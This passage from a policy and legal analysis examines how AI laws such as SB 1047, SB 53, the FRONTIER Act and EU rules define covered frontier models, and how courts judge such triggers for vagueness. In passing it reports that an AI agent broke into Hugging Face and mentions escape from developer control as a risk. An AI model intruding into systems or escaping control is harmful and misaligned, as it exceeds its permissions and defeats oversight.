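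Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed SB 1047. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* reports that opponents argued the bill would stifle innovation, and that the State Assembly then amended it repeatedly. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the most common criticism of the trigger was that falling compute prices would make it cover far more than frontier models.

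The final text replaced the performance clause with a minimum cost. A model trained from scratch counted only if it took more than 10^26 operations and those operations cost more than $100 million. The developer was to reasonably assess that cost using average cloud prices at the start of training. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 1 January 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency was to set new compute figures, but it could not change the dollar amounts. If it issued no regulation, the old figures would still apply.

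The two texts would soon have covered different sets of models. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by two-thirds each year, and the price of compute halves every two years. The starting price is Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations in 2024. The table shows the smallest model, in operations, that each text would have covered if the agency had kept the threshold at 10^26.

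| Year | May 2024 text (performance clause) | Final text (cost floor) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 5.7 × 10^26 |

By 2028 the performance clause would have covered a model that cost about $200,000 to train, which a university laboratory could afford. The final text would have covered only models more than 400 times larger. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the May version as guarding against missing capable models that used little compute, and the final version as guarding against including models that were cheap to train.

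The final text was much easier to plan for. A developer would have known when training began whether the law covered its model, from its own budget and published cloud prices. The agency's power to set the compute figure added some uncertainty, since a company planning in 2025 to train a model in 2027 could not have looked that figure up. But whatever figure the agency chose, a model trained from scratch for less than $100 million would have stayed outside the law. The drawback was that California would have needed a new statute to cover a cheaper model that turned out to be dangerous.

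### The veto, and the law that followed

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it would impose strict duties on large models even when people used them for basic tasks.

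The amendments had strengthened the first complaint by removing the one clause that could have covered a small model because of its capabilities. That clause would not have fully met the complaint, because it was based on general performance, and a specialized biology model such as ESM3 could do poorly on general benchmarks. The federal executive order of 2023 dealt with this problem without testing capability, by setting a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Lawmakers can therefore allow for some differences in risk within a compute threshold if they know beforehand which kinds of model worry them.

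OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, supported Newsom's point about size. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1 improved by using more compute to "think" about each question, which a threshold for training compute doesn't count. Its small version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 figure but imposes lighter duties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes a "very light-touch approach", in which developers explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks but the state prescribes no standards for doing so. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030. A crude trigger does less harm when the duties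 are light, because a developer whose harmless model is covered mainly has to do some reporting.

SB 53 has two tiers. A developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, and must publish basic information with each new model and report serious incidents. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

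The revenue test gives companies a little notice. A developer whose revenue passes $500 million in September knows that the heavier duties will start on 1 January. Those four months are shorter than the 12-month compliance program in the earlier worked example, but a finance department can usually see such growth coming well before September, without testing a model.

Under SB 53, capability matters only after the law covers a company, through the risk thresholds that each large developer sets for itself. The legislature therefore did not have to choose a test of dangerous capability. The drawback is that two developers may set very different thresholds, and the least cautious one decides for itself how much the law requires of it.

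### Who can change the numbers

A fixed number goes out of date, so someone has to be able to change it. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General use regulation to adjust the definition of which developers the law covers. Legislators removed that power and instead required the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, and to send recommendations to the legislature.

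This process is about as predictable for companies as updating can be. They can read the recommendations before legislators act on them and argue against them in public hearings. An ordinary California statute takes effect on the 1 January after it passes, as SB 53 did, so a change recommended in January 2027 would bind companies in 2028 at the earliest, unless legislators treated it as urgent. The same delay is a problem if the definition misses a dangerous model. An agency could act sooner under SB 1047's approach, although that bill let its agency change only the compute figure.

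Business groups won several of these amendments but still did not support the bill. In September 2025, the Assembly committee listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest changes. Anthropic supported the bill.

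### New York, Illinois and a failed bill in Utah

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 (Tam, *United States*). Like SB 53, it combines a compute threshold with a company-size test. Illinois's SB 315, also law, adds annual independent compliance audits from 2028, the kind of requirement that California dropped. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. As of December 2026, only SB 53 has been in force all year.

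Utah's legislature considered the same design in HB 286, which would have covered developers that train models above 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". Companies could easily have applied the bill's test, but its opponents did not want a state law at all.

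The states' similar numbers make planning easier for a company that operates nationally, but they don't guarantee the same result everywhere. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a compute threshold leaves open whether to count the compute a developer spends on synthetic data, on a failed run that it restarts, or on an experimental technique that yields nothing. If models keep learning while people use them, a state would also have to decide whether all the compute spent during use counts as training.

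Such choices can decide whether a law covers a model. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that training after the main run made up 10% to 20% of a model's total training compute, and they expected the share to grow. If a main run takes 8.5 × 10^25 operations, the total is about 9.4 × 10^25 at a 10% share and 1.06 × 10^26 at 20%. Only the second total is above the threshold, and a state that counted only the main run would cover neither model.

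### What Congress has proposed

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. The bill closest to the states' approach is the FRONTIER Act, whose first version came out in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model by the same 10^26 operations and counts fine-tuning and other later training toward the total. To be a "large frontier developer", a company must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. The calculation is repeated on the first day of every month.

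The bill would give each company its own start date. A large developer would have to publish and follow a safety framework by one year after the bill becomes law or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Suppose the bill has been law for years and a laboratory that already has a large enough model and enough revenue starts spending $50 million a month. It qualifies after 20 months, when its spending reaches $1 billion, and its duties begin about three months later. If its compliance program takes 12 months, it has to start preparing around month 11, when it has spent $550 million. Ninety days would be far too short to prepare, but the company can predict the date from its budget.

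The July text also protects companies from unexpected changes by the regulator. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but never lower them, and a change would take effect at least 180 days after publication. A company outside the law could therefore be sure that no regulation would bring it in. Under the same section, the thresholds are supposed to cover developers whose activities pose catastrophic risk, but if small developers began to build dangerous models, Congress would have to act to bring them under the law.

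In November, Representative Lori Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would leave stronger state laws in place. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the revised bill with two others from around the start of December. They find it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A company could plan when to apply but not when it could start selling, because the approval date would depend on the length of the evaluation and its results. According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill would in effect put into law what the Trump administration already does.

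Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would begin 18 months after it became law, which would leave six months to spare for a 12-month compliance program. The Commerce Secretary, however, would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, could require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow.

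Hashim calls the delay the draft's biggest problem. At the pace METR measured in November, leading models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, so they would double five times in 18 months, a 32-fold increase. A start date that suits compliance staff could therefore leave several generations of models outside the rules. The draft's emergency power covers some of that gap. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says officials could use the power when a model poses "a serious and immediate danger", but a company cannot plan for an emergency order.

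### How companies responded

Technology trade groups have been fairly comfortable with federal rules that cover only large companies. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports that the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the June draft that FRONTIER grew out of. That draft covered developers with a frontier model and at least $500 million in yearly revenue, such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. It would also have blocked some state laws for three years, so their support is weak evidence of which trigger they prefer.

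Anthropic went further and wrote its own bill, which Politico published in October. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the policy framework behind it. The rules would cover developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. These developers would test their models, publish safety plans and let outside evaluators review them.

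The draft uses a different trigger for blocking a model. The government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticizes the draft because the judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and because the department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

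Those features would make the law very predictable for the companies it covers, since the rules could hardly change and no single official could halt a model. Anthropic had a reason to want that predictability. The US government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. For the public, the same features mean that the government might fail to stop a model in time even if an evaluator found it dangerous. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the part that overrides state laws, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

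On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a stricter approach. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models further, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop its successor. Because the wait has a known length, a company could plan for it if the law makes clear which models count as powerful.

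The White House has instead used a fixed date. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The date is certain, but companies learned of it about a month ahead, which is less notice than FRONTIER's 90 days.

### Covering the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that lawmakers should drop model tests and instead regulate large developers as companies. Their sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. American law already treats banks and insurers this way, because their products change quickly and a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. It regulates drugs product by product because they change little once approved.

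Part of the argument for a threshold based on research spending is that companies could plan around it, since they know their budgets and spending changes more slowly than technology. Legislators also find spending easier to follow, and the law wouldn't need to define when an altered model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities they have found, and also before any decision that could bring a large gain in capability. Most reports would then be due on set dates, even though they were about capability.

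They also see a flaw in capability triggers that better tests would not remove. If duties begin when a developer finds a dangerous ability, the developer has a reason not to look for it, and the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about frontier models. Under company-based coverage, the duties apply whatever the test results are, so a developer loses less by testing. It may still have other reasons to avoid bad results, such as delays to a release.

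Some risks also come from the company rather than from any one model. A developer may guard a valuable algorithm badly, or fail to screen staff who could sabotage its safety systems. A rule that covers only models would miss these risks. Splitting a company into smaller units to stay under the spending limit would probably not work, because courts and regulators already disregard such structures in banking and labor law, and there are so few frontier developers that an attempt would be obvious.

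The choice between revenue and spending matters. The table shows how five definitions apply to a hypothetical laboratory that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, spends $2 billion a year on research and sells nothing.

| Definition | Company test | Covers the laboratory? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, heavier duties | More than $500 million revenue last year | No |
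| FRONTIER Act (July text), large developers | More than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion spending over 36 months | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | At least $500 million earned from the system last year | No |
| Anthropic's framework | More than $500 million AI revenue or more than $1 billion research spending a year | Yes |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | More than $1 billion research spending, last year or planned this year | Yes |

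The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the act covers only systems offered to others. Its sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into the platform Hugging Face, but that agent ran on a model OpenAI had not released. Revenue is easy to measure, but it comes only after release, and a model can do damage before then. A spending test avoids this problem because a developer has to pay for a model before it exists.

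Neither test covers a small company with a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this perhaps the more concerning objection to their proposal, and say they have no very good answer for risky systems that lag behind the most advanced models. They expect the largest developers will still need their own rules because the most advanced models pose distinct risks. For the risks from other models, they recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They doubt that strict limits on who may possess powerful models would work without international cooperation.

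The gap is less serious the longer dangerous abilities stay expensive. Under the assumptions used for SB 1047 above, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year, so an ability that takes $100 million to reach today would cost $1 million in a little over three years. A law that covers only large companies would apply to the first developers to reach that ability, and regulators would have those three years to learn from them before developers outside the law could afford it too.

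## Could a court strike down a capability trigger as too vague?

Once a capability trigger becomes law in the United States, companies can sue to have it struck down as void for vagueness, arguing that ordinary people cannot tell what it requires or that it invites arbitrary enforcement. The Supreme Court treats a rule as unconstitutionally vague if its meaning is unclear, but not merely because it depends on a fact that is hard to establish. Difficulty measuring capability therefore does not by itself make a trigger vague, and a trigger's chances in court depend mostly on its wording.

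### What the Supreme Court counts as vague

The vagueness doctrine comes from the constitutional guarantee that the government will not take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), a construction company challenged an Oklahoma law that required firms working for the state to pay at least the "current rate" of daily wages in the "locality". Employers in the area paid several rates, and the law did not say which one counted or how far a locality extended. The Supreme Court struck down the law because people of ordinary intelligence would have to guess what it meant and would disagree.

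In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Court explained that a vague law also lets police, judges and juries decide each case by their own preferences. It still upheld a ban on noise that disturbs a school in session, because people can tell from the facts whether a protest is disrupting classes. The justices reasoned that nobody can expect laws to be mathematically exact, since they are written in words.

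Courts are stricter about vagueness in some laws than in others. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an Illinois village's ordinance requiring a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs", and set out a sliding scale. As Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* summarizes it, courts are stricter with criminal laws and laws that threaten constitutional rights, and more lenient with civil laws, economic regulations and laws that punish only people who knew what they were doing.

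The Court was lenient partly because it expected businesses, which have to plan carefully anyway, to read the relevant law before they act. A business that is unsure can often ask the regulator what a rule means. If a company guesses wrong, a civil penalty does less damage than prison, and a knowledge requirement protects a company that misread the law in good faith.

A frontier AI law such as SB 53, which regulates a small number of developers and has civil penalties of up to $1 million, would normally get the lenient treatment. But courts sometimes strike down civil laws for vagueness too. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out a vague clause used in deportation cases, which are civil. *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* matters more to AI developers because it comes from the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California and eight other states. In March 2026,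 that court kept two parts of a California law on children's online safety blocked because it was unclear what they prohibited. The judges objected to open-ended terms like "materially detrimental" and "well-being", according to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026).

The most useful precedent for critics of capability triggers is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). A federal law set a minimum sentence of 15 years for certain offenders with three earlier convictions for violent felonies, which included any crime involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to estimate the risk posed by the "ordinary case" of the crime, not by what the offender had actually done. The Court found that the clause did not make clear how to estimate this risk, since nothing told judges what an ordinary burglary, for example, looks like. It also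 did not make clear how much risk was enough. Either uncertainty might have been tolerable alone, but together they made the clause invalid.

The clause's record in court also counted against it. The Court had applied it in four cases since 2007, using a new test almost every time, and lower courts could not agree on which facts to consider. Justice Scalia, who wrote the opinion, gave that disagreement more weight than disputes about particular crimes, because even clear laws produce close cases. A capability trigger could therefore survive its first lawsuit but fail a later one if years of rulings showed that judges could not agree on how to apply it.

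*Johnson* does not rule out imprecise standards. The Court objected to applying a phrase such as "substantial risk" to an imagined crime, but it saw no general problem with laws that apply such a phrase to what a person actually did.

### Hard to define or hard to measure

In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished an unclear rule from a fact that is hard to prove. A lower court had struck down a federal ban on offering or requesting child sexual abuse material, partly because it could imagine messages that might or might not break the law. The Supreme Court reversed, since people can imagine close cases under virtually any law. It held that a law is vague when it is unclear which fact the government has to prove, or in its words, because of "the indeterminacy of precisely what that fact is". Whether someone held a belief may be hard to find out, but the answer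 is either yes or no. By contrast, whether conduct is "annoying", the word in a city ordinance that the Court had struck down in 1971, depends on who is judging.

Test error and chance can make it hard to prove whether a model meets a trigger, but they don't make the trigger vague. Suppose a law covers any model that scores at least 80% on a specified test in a single official run. The model in the earlier example, with an average score of 79%, has a 43% chance of reaching 80%, so its developer cannot foresee the result. But everyone knows which score counts, and one run settles whether the law covers the model. The uncertainty makes planning harder but doesn't give the developer a constitutional claim.

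A law covering models that "can complete one-hour tasks" does not specify how often a model must succeed, so nobody could say whether it covered Claude Opus 4.5, even with exact measurements. Drafters create the same kind of uncertainty when they leave open which tools a model gets, how much testers may spend or how many attempts count.

Leaving such a choice open does not automatically make a law invalid. Judges often interpret unclear laws, and Justice Stevens, in a separate opinion in *Williams*, cited the old principle that courts must try every reasonable reading before they strike a law down. A judge might decide, for instance, that "can complete" means succeeding more often than not. But in *Johnson* the majority rejected a reading, proposed in dissent, that would have saved the clause, because it was inconsistent with the rest of the law. A company that relies on a judge to settle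 the meaning also won't know the answer until the case is over.

Companies get less protection from *Williams* than criminal defendants do. The Court said that the requirement of proof beyond a reasonable doubt addresses close cases. In most civil cases, the government only has to show that its claim is more likely than not true. A developer whose model tests right at the line could therefore lose on weak evidence, and the vagueness doctrine would not help it.

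### Four wordings

SB 53's trigger, more than 10^26 operations, is the safest from a vagueness challenge of the wordings American lawmakers have considered. A developer knows its own compute, and a judge does not have to weigh anything. Which operations to count is still in doubt, but that matters only to a developer close to the threshold. A developer at 5 × 10^26 could not rely on that doubt, because someone whose conduct a law clearly covers generally cannot complain that it is vague for others. Opponents can fairly call the number arbitrary and a poor measure of danger, but neither flaw makes it vague, and courts uphold ordinary economic rules if the legislature had any rational reason for them.

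SB 1047's performance clause, which California's legislators later removed, is the most open to a vagueness challenge. It covered models with "similar or greater performance" to a kind of 2024 model that hardly existed yet, so a developer would have had to compare its model with an imagined one. *Johnson* quotes a 1914 decision that contrasts a rule about actual facts with one about "an imaginary condition other than the facts", and finds the imaginary kind much less predictable. The clause also named no benchmarks and did not define how close counted as "similar". A company could argue that the clause had both of the faults in *Johnson*, since it was unclear how to estimate performance and how much performance was enough.

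California could have replied that the bill regulated businesses, that the clause covered only models that could "reasonably be expected" to perform this well, and that courts routinely apply standards of reasonableness. *Johnson* quotes with approval an old ruling that people often have to estimate matters of degree correctly to stay within the law. The state's case would also have become easier over time, because today's leading models are so far ahead of any 2024 model that no judge would hesitate to find them covered. On the assumptions in the earlier table, the doubtful cases in 2026 would be models trained with about 10^25 operations.

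However, a law can be too vague even if some cases clearly fall under it. *Johnson* cites a law against "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, which the Court had struck down even though charging $1,000 for a pound of sugar would obviously have broken it. Under *Hoffman Estates*, a company challenging a law as a whole had to show that it was vague in all its applications, but the Congressional Research Service notes that *Johnson* appeared to reject that standard. A leading developer would still have trouble winning on its own facts, but a smaller one near the line might have persuaded a court to strike down the clause for everyone.

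The broader definition in Executive Order 14110, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", falls somewhere in between. The order put no number on "high" or "serious", so it also left unclear how to measure them and how much was enough. But a judge would apply those words to a real model that evaluators can test, and the Court in *Johnson* approved of qualitative standards for real conduct. The order's examples also help, because they all concern very large harms. The Court said in *Johnson* that a list can make a phrase more confusing if its items have little in common, as when "shades of red" follows a list that includes navy blue.

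A court would probably accept this wording for a duty to report to the government, especially if the law penalized only knowing violations. It might well reject the wording as the basis for a prison sentence. The order also did not rely on the wording alone, since compute determined which companies had to report until the Commerce Department defined the technical conditions.

A named test with a set score is as clear as a compute threshold if the law also specifies everything that affects the score. A law that said only "80% on ARC-AGI-3" would not be clear, because GPT-6 Astra scored below 80% on one setup and above it on the other. A judge could reasonably choose either setup, so the company could fairly say it had no warning of which would apply. The law would also have to name the version of the test.

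The wording courts would most easily uphold is also the first to go out of date, so someone needs the power to update it and must notify companies of each change.

### When an agency decides what a rule means

A legislature can leave the details of a capability trigger to an agency. In *United States v. Davis* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the vagueness doctrine rests on due process and on the separation of powers, under which legislators, rather than prosecutors and judges, should decide what the law forbids. An agency that defined "dangerous capability" one company at a time, after the fact, would be open to attack on both grounds. A vagueness challenge would be much weaker if the legislature set the aim and the agency published the test and the threshold score before any duties began.

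Under the fair-notice rule, courts also bar agencies from punishing a company for breaking a rule whose meaning it could not have known. In *General Electric Co. v. EPA* (1995), the Environmental Protection Agency had fined the company $25,000 for how it disposed of PCBs, toxic chemicals once common in electrical equipment. General Electric had distilled a contaminated solvent to reuse some of it, and the agency read its regulations as forbidding that step. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted the agency's reading but canceled the fine. It asked whether a company acting in good faith could have identified the agency's standard with "ascertainable certainty" from the regulations and other public statements, and concluded that General Electric could not have. Parts of the agency had even disagreed with each other about what the regulations meant.

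If two officials in the same agency disagreed over whether an AI company had crossed a loosely worded threshold, such as Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration", the company could cite their disagreement as evidence that it had no fair notice.

The Supreme Court applied the same principle in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012). The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated isolated swear words on television. In 2004 it announced that a single one could be indecent, and applied the new policy to programs that had aired earlier. It also fined the ABC network and its affiliates about $1.24 million over seven seconds of nudity in a 2003 episode of a police drama. The justices set the decisions aside because the broadcasters had no fair notice when the programs aired. They left the commission free to change its policy for the future.

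The same problem would arise under a capability trigger whenever an agency updated its test. In the earlier example, METR's new tasks would have put GPT-5 over a three-hour line months after its release. An agency in METR's place could have applied the duties to OpenAI from then on, but it could not have fined OpenAI for the months before the official figure changed.

Fair notice does not replace a notice period, though. It protects a company from being punished for past conduct, but it does not stop an agency from ordering the company to hold its model back until it complies. In the earlier worked example, that delay was the expensive part. A company also learns whether it had fair notice only when a court rules, which is too late to help it plan. A clear trigger can impose duties on the day a model crosses it without being void for vagueness, because the doctrine concerns what a law means,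 not how long a company has to prepare.

### What judges have said about AI laws

Companies have begun to challenge state AI laws as too vague. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX, brought both of the main cases. Neither concerns a capability trigger, but they give some idea of how a judge would treat one.

The Colorado case concerns SB 24-205, signed in May 2024. It would have required companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as those about jobs, loans and housing. The state attorney general could have sought up to $20,000 per violation, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). xAI sued on 9 April 2026, claiming the law violated free speech and equal protection, regulated business outside Colorado and was too vague.

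xAI argued that the law was too vague because it did not adequately define "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" or "historical discrimination", and left too much to the attorney general's later rules. Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* quotes its argument that this "invites arbitrary enforcement", since only the attorney general could enforce the law. The law did define algorithmic discrimination, as differential treatment that disfavors people because of a protected characteristic, so part of the argument was about whether that definition was adequate. Rules that an agency publishes before enforcing a law can also cure vagueness, so it is hard to judge a complaint like this before the rules exist.

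On 24 April the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* describes this as the Trump administration's first use of litigation to limit state AI regulation. The department's complaint alleges that the law violates equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The department did not take up the vagueness claim.

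Three days later, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung ordered Colorado not to enforce the law for the time being. The state had agreed to the halt, and the judge did not consider whether xAI's claims were right, though some accounts say that the court blocked the law. All sides expected the legislature to change the law soon. Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* describes the new version as narrower and based mainly on giving people notice.

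Colorado's duties were originally due to begin on 1 February 2026. In 2025 legislators could not agree on how to change the law, so they postponed the start to 30 June 2026. Before any duty had begun, the replacement, SB 26-189, postponed it again to 1 January 2027, eleven months after the original date.

Even the January date does not determine when the attorney general can start enforcing the law. Under the April order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, xAI has 28 days after the state adopts final rules to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would suspend the law while the case continues. The attorney general cannot act on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the judge rules on that request. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills,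 2026) reports that the attorney general published proposed rules on 11 August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October.

In effect, enforcement in Colorado now starts when certain conditions are met, with no date by which it must begin. A company can work out the 28-day and 14-day periods, but not when the state will finish its rules or how long the judge will take. The agreement saved companies from preparing for a law that was about to change, but it made the next law harder to plan for. As of 16 November, the docket showed no request for an injunction, so no judge had considered whether the Colorado law is vague.

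xAI's California case has gone further. AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train their systems. xAI sued three days before the law took effect, claiming that it forced the company to give up trade secrets and to speak against its will, and that it was vague. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes the ruling, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of it.

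xAI had argued that nobody could tell what "dataset" and "data point" mean, or what a complete summary contains. The judge accepted that "high-level summary" was not perfectly clear by itself, but a list of twelve required topics follows it. The list is not exhaustive, and he thought that was probably enough, since the Ninth Circuit has upheld laws that give no list of factors at all. He also noticed that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint. xAI had asked whether the law covered systems licensed from others, but had not shown that it had any, so he did not decide that question.

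In the preliminary ruling, Judge Bernal found that xAI was unlikely to win its vagueness claim on the existing record, but said that later evidence might change the result. The claim still has some support. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) notes that the statute does not specify how detailed the summary must be and that the attorney general had issued no guidance.

xAI appealed, and a Ninth Circuit panel heard the case on 18 November. The judges appeared skeptical of xAI's position, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported. Judge Bernal's order is therefore the only ruling on vagueness in the two cases, and it went against the company.

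His point about the word "dataset" would make it harder for a developer to challenge a capability trigger. OpenAI has applied its own "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity to its GPT-6.2 models, so it would struggle to convince a judge that it could not understand a similar phrase in a statute. A state could strengthen its position by borrowing the industry's terms, but companies define them differently, so the law would have to choose one definition.

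A ruling for xAI on vagueness would probably do less damage to other AI laws than a ruling on free speech, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Vagueness depends on the words of a particular statute, which a legislature can rewrite. A ruling that applied the strictest free-speech test could endanger the reporting duties in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Under *Hoffman Estates*, courts also demand more clarity from laws that threaten constitutional rights such as free speech, so a capability trigger that starts a duty to publish reports might get less leniency than economic rules usually do.

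### Legal certainty in Europe

European companies cannot use the American doctrine, but EU law has a counterpart called the principle of legal certainty. Rules must be clear and precise enough for people to know their rights and obligations and act accordingly. The EU's courts can strike down a measure that fails this standard, or refuse to let authorities enforce it. Governments cited legal certainty as a policy reason for fixed dates in the AI Omnibus, but a law needs much less certainty than a fixed date provides to survive in court.

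The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld a directive with an undefined key term in the *Intertanko* case (2008). The directive required member states to punish pollution from ships caused by "serious negligence", and shipping organizations argued that this was too vague. The court found that the term has a recognized meaning in national legal systems, and read it as an obvious breach of a duty of care that the person could and should have met. Member states would also write more specific rules when they put the directive into national law.

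The AI Act's relative trigger, which compares a model with "the most advanced models", would probably survive a similar challenge. It applies to a few expert companies, and the Act lists criteria that the Commission must consider when it designates a model, including compute, benchmark results and number of users. But the *Intertanko* reasoning does not fit perfectly, because "most advanced" has no settled legal meaning and the Act is a regulation that applies directly, so national legislators will not fill in the details. A developer whose model is slightly behind the leaders would have the best case, though it would probably have to challenge its own designation rather than the Act as a whole.

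Legal certainty protects companies more firmly against secret rules. In the *Heinrich* case (2009), staff at Vienna airport had ordered a passenger off a plane for carrying tennis rackets in his hand luggage. The EU's list of items forbidden in the cabin was in an unpublished annex. The Court of Justice held that the annex could not impose obligations on individuals, because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them.

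This matters for capability tests because testers keep tasks secret to stop developers from training for them, and tasks about weapons may be dangerous to publish. *Heinrich* probably leaves room for secret questions, much as a driving examiner need not announce the route. A secret pass mark or test setup would be much harder to defend, since these determine what the rule is. A European regulator that wanted a capability trigger to hold up in court would have to publish the procedure and the pass mark, even if it kept every task secret.

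## How do other laws give notice after a measured trigger?

Even if a trigger is perfectly clear, a company may have to comply on the day it crosses the threshold. Laws in other fields often avoid this by setting a fixed notice period after the trigger. A company can't predict years ahead when it will reach a given size, but it knows how many months it will then have before new duties begin.

### Counting users, then four months

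The EU's Digital Services Act governs how online services deal with illegal content and related harms. Its heaviest duties, such as yearly risk assessments and independent audits, apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Under the text that the Council of the European Union published, services report their user counts every six months, and the European Commission then designates those that have reached the threshold. The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company, which must finish its first risk assessment by then.

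The threshold hardly changes. It is 45 million, a tenth of the EU's population, and the Commission has to adjust it only if the population changes by at least 5% from its 2020 level. By October 2025 the population had grown by only 2.7 million, according to the European Commission's *Application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025). The law also keeps services near the threshold from moving in and out of coverage. A service loses its designation only after a full year below 45 million, and its extra duties end four months after the decision to end the designation.

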